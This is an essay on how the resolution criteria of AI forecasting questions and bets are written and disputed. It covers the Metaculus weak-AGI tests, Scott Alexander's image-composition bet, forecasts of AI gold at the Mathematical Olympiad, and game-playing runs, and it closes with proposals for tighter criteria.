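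The mathematics test is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the exam pages and reach the 75th percentile of human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of the ten research problems in First Proof's third round, would presumably find this easy. But the rules also require the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Traders in a related Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, pointed out that current models have probably seen SAT questions and that no developer would remove them just to meet Metaculus's rules. A strict reading of this requirement could disqualify almost every leading model, whatever its ability, and only the developer could check whether a model meets it.

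The clause was a sensible guard against memorised answers. An exam written after the model's training would be a better guard, but the rules specify the SAT of about 2015 to 2020, and the SAT has since changed to a digital format.

The requirement that the system be "unified" excludes a bundle of specialised programs. The same system should be able, for example, to explain its SAT reasoning and describe what it sees during a game. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, but by three different models. The requirement is easier to meet now that one model can read images, chat and play games.

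### A paused game of Montezuma's Revenge

The last test is to learn Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from a recorded game needed about 50 billion frames, over 2,300 times as many. Go-Explore relied on saved games and was not a general system.

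whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an earlier attempt with Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer, which struggled with spatial relationships. It identifies this clause as the reason the question was still open, and argues that the general abilities of GPT-3 and Agent57 had settled the matter "in spirit" in 2020.

In September 2026, Joey Krug ran GPT-6 Astra on the game, with frequent pauses to let the model think. Astra completed two levels before the run stopped at level 3. Whether this met the Metaculus clause depends on how one reads the wording.

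| Reading of the clause | What it implies for Krug's run |
|---|---|
| 100 hours of game time | Pauses are free; the run passes if it used less than 100 hours of play |
| 100 hours on the clock | Pauses count, so their length decides |
| Continuous play in real time | The run fails |
| Every room on the first level | Reaching level 3 is not enough, since a player can finish a level without entering every room |
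| Learning with no help from written guides | The run almost certainly fails, because guides to the game are all over the internet |

Counting game time seems the most natural reading. Learning programs usually play much faster than people, and the word "equivalent" suggests that the writer wanted to limit how much experience the programs got. Pausing removes the need for fast reactions but not the need to explore. Someone who wanted to know whether an AI can play the way a person does would reasonably reject the run.

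Counting elapsed time and counting active play can give very different totals. tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* describes a user called cozyblaze's run of another game, in which about two hours of active play took almost 24 hours. At that ratio, a limit of 100 elapsed hours would allow only about eight hours of play. The software also gave Astra the player's coordinates with the screenshots, and the Metaculus rule on visual inputs would not allow those coordinates.

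Even under the most generous reading, Krug's run satisfies only one of the four requirements. But the question does not require a demonstration of all four, because the rules also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system could pass. The company with the most to gain from a pass can therefore confirm it, even though outsiders wrote the threshold.

If people dispute a claim that the milestone has been reached, Anthony and two AI experts of Anthony's choosing decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, not the day of the vote. A forecaster could therefore learn in 2027 that the milestone was reached in 2026.

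### Five prompts and a red basketball

The bet on image generation had clearer rules. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things named in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this, while a commenter called Vitor thought a real solution might require something close to full human intelligence.

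Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best model available, with Alexander choosing the model, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct "in every particular". If the two disagreed, a writer known as Gwern would decide.

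Because the bet allowed ten attempts per prompt, it tested whether a model could produce a correct image at all rather than how reliably it could do so. A model that draws each scene correctly 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one good image in ten for any given prompt. Its chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, and so winning the bet, is 77%. With only one image per prompt, its chance of winning would be under 1%.

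Alexander declared victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried the prompts on four models and judged the results himself. Of two Google models, Imagen passed three prompts and PARTI passed two. PARTI also got a third prompt right, but only in its 11th image, and the limit was ten.

Alexander's choice of model was within the terms, but he had also changed the prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots. In his 2022 post he called this a "not-in-the-original-bet" demand, but in 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to it. When marking the images, he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, partly because he thought that asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. He disclosed both the substitution and this reasoning when he claimed the win.

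Many readers disagreed with Alexander's marking, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. That gives one clear pass, or two if a tie counts. Alexander could not win without the farmer, so he withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

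Waiting also took away Alexander's freedom to stop at the first favourable result. With that freedom, he would have had another chance to win through lenient marking each time a new model came out, while Vitor could not win before June 2025. Psychologists who keep adding participants until a result becomes significant have the same advantage.

The result still depended on how strict the judge was. A prediction contest asked whether any AI would meet the bet's terms by the end of 2023, and forecasters put the chance that Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, would say yes at 62%. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen said no. DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts, and even the basketballs he accepted tended to look more orange than red. Some forecasters were furious. They had been predicting Chen's standards as well as the progress of AI.

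By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had probably met the bet's conditions. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the model four out of five after generating only four images per prompt. Alexander reviewed a claim from that month about the same model and gave it three. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run.

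On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o. By Alexander's count, it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he accepted the ball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. The colour no longer mattered, because the model had passed two more prompts than it needed to.

After the verdict, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had a strong claim to have won on the bet's specific terms, but disputed the underlying claim that AI had mastered composition. Alexander himself reports that 4o failed on a harder prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key. Success on five short prompts could show that image models had improved a great deal since 2022, but not that they could follow any description a person could.

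### Olympiad gold

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly compared forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, according to the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

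The two forecasters had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing test proposal that required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist. The market kept the challenge's time limits and its requirement that the AI be built before the exam. It would resolve to YES if either forecaster acknowledged a success.

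In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their systems had reached gold-medal standard.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | An unreleased reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Who marked it | Three former Olympiad medallists, recruited by the company | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
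| Time | Two sessions of four and a half hours | The same limit |
| Stated conditions | No internet or other tools | General hints on Olympiad problems in the model's instructions |

Who marked the proofs mattered because the cutoff for gold that year was exactly 35 points, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver. Google's score is the stronger evidence because it came from the people who mark the students' papers. OpenAI chose its own markers, although it published the proofs for others to check.

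Neither system met the original Grand Challenge, because neither was open source. Both met Yudkowsky's version, which required only that the ability exist. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites the Google result and lists Olympiad gold as the only one of five settled forecasts that came true.

The requirement for an AI "built before the IMO" had caused an argument earlier that year. Some Manifold traders thought a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Others said only a model built before the exam could qualify. Christiano sided with the stricter traders and said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. His ruling prevented leaked answers from deciding the outcome, but it came three years after the forecast, when traders had already bet play money on both sides.

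Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and specified how to identify that problem. In 2025 the procedure picked problem 6, which all the gold-level models failed, according to Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Only one of the two events Christiano thought unlikely had therefore happened. Winning gold and solving the hardest problem are not interchangeable measures of Olympiad ability.

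The result is also modest evidence about who is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by a factor of about two. If the event had not happened, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%).

### Writing the criteria

These disputes suggest several rules for question writers, the first of which is to state which changes are permitted. *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, another Manifold market, barred mid-game help with anything specific that the model was stuck on. It also offered rewards for improvements to the criteria, a simple way to get the kind of early review that registered reports provide.

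Rules like this still leave hard cases. In *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer*, traders argued over the run in which Gemini completed Pokémon Blue. The run's developer had told Gemini to speak to a certain character twice to get a key, because a bug in the game made this necessary. One trader thought this might invalidate the run, and another replied that a person who didn't know about the bug might have got stuck too. The question's writer could avoid this argument by stating either that any hint about a named place or character disqualifies a run, or that hints about bugs are allowed.

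The rules should state how many attempts are allowed, and the claimant should report how many were made. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that Astra won the notoriously difficult dungeon game on its third attempt. Kenny published all three runs, discussed the cost, and disclosed that Astra could consult outside material, including the game's source code. That is enough to settle whether a language model has ever won under those conditions. But if a question allows unlimited attempts, even an agent that wins one game in 20 has a better than even chance of winning at least once in 14 games.

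If the writer cares about reliability, the criteria should therefore specify a success rate. They should also name a judge with no stake in the result and cover what happens if a contest closes or nobody runs the test. Metaculus's question about a stronger form of general AI, archived by Longterm Wiki, is clearer on some of this. It requires only one demonstration, if the site's administrators find the test well designed.

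Here is how a writer might tighten the Montezuma's Revenge clause.

| Item | Metaculus wording or gap | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Less than 100 hours of real-time play, or the equivalent | At most 21.6 million frames before the test; pauses allowed, with total time reported |
| Inputs | Just visual inputs | Screenshots only, with no coordinates or data from the game's memory |
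| Controls | Standard controls | Joystick and button, with random delays (sticky actions) and no saved games |
| Prior knowledge | "Learn" | Guides in the training data allowed; no looking things up during play |
| Attempts | Not stated | Ten games after practice ends, all published |
| Success | Explore all 24 rooms | Enter all 24 within a single game, in at least five of the ten |
| Judge | The developer, or a panel in a dispute | A named outsider who checks the recordings |
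| If nobody tries | Not stated | The question writer tests three leading public models in the final month |

Ten games would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A system with a true success rate of 30% per game would still pass the test about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% would pass about 95% of the time. A writer who needed to distinguish such systems more reliably would have to ask for more games.

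A forecaster can set many of these conditions in a few lines, as Cotra did in her forecasts for 2026. One forecast was that an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special fine-tuning and with a generic harness that gave no more help than an existing public one. Where the computing budget was unclear, she would allow about as much as a person would be paid for the same work.

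Even so, another of Cotra's forecasts became difficult to score. She had predicted that an AI could make a decent visual novel (a simple story game) from a one-paragraph prompt. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she reports that two AI models, Sol and Fable, rated this as probably true, citing games on sale whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had guided most of those games through many revisions. She also thought that a good harness could probably meet her strict criteria, but nobody had tested this.

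In such cases, the judge can publish the verdict under each reasonable reading as well as the official one. For the 2022 images, this would have meant reporting one pass under a strict majority, two if ties counted and three by Alexander's own marking. This would have shown readers that the outcome of the bet depended on the farmer image. A judge should still choose one reading for the payout, preferably before seeing the results.

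### When the criteria miss the point

Detailed criteria can exclude what people wanted to forecast. Yudkowsky made this objection to the open-source rule, and the SAT clause is a better example. A model could be far better at mathematics than any SAT candidate and still fail because of what was in its training data. Each added condition makes it more likely that one of them will block a real success, or that developers will meet them all with a system built for the test.

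One alternative is to ask about the ability directly and let experts decide. For his Manifold market on "weak AGI", Victor Li borrowed Metaculus's headline but replaced the four tests with his own judgment and the agreement of most industry experts. Traders asked whether a system could count if it failed Montezuma's Revenge or had never been given the Turing test. Others objected that industry experts would exaggerate what their own products could do.

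Li expected AI to deserve the label by the end of 2025, but he bet on NO because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. The share price in his market, 29% at one point, was therefore partly a forecast of expert opinion. A low price could mean that traders expected weak systems or cautious experts, and there was no way to tell which from the price alone.

A better solution is to ask separate questions about the letter and the spirit of a milestone. One would specify a test in detail, and the other would ask a named panel to vote on a set date on whether AI has the broader ability. If a system passes the test but the panel votes no, forecasters learn that the test was too narrow. If the panel votes yes before any system has passed, they can look for the clause in the test that prevented a pass. For the image bet, a second question might have asked Gwern and two sceptics whether image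 models could follow most prompts that a human illustrator could. Alexander could then have won his $100 in June 2025 even if the panel had voted no.
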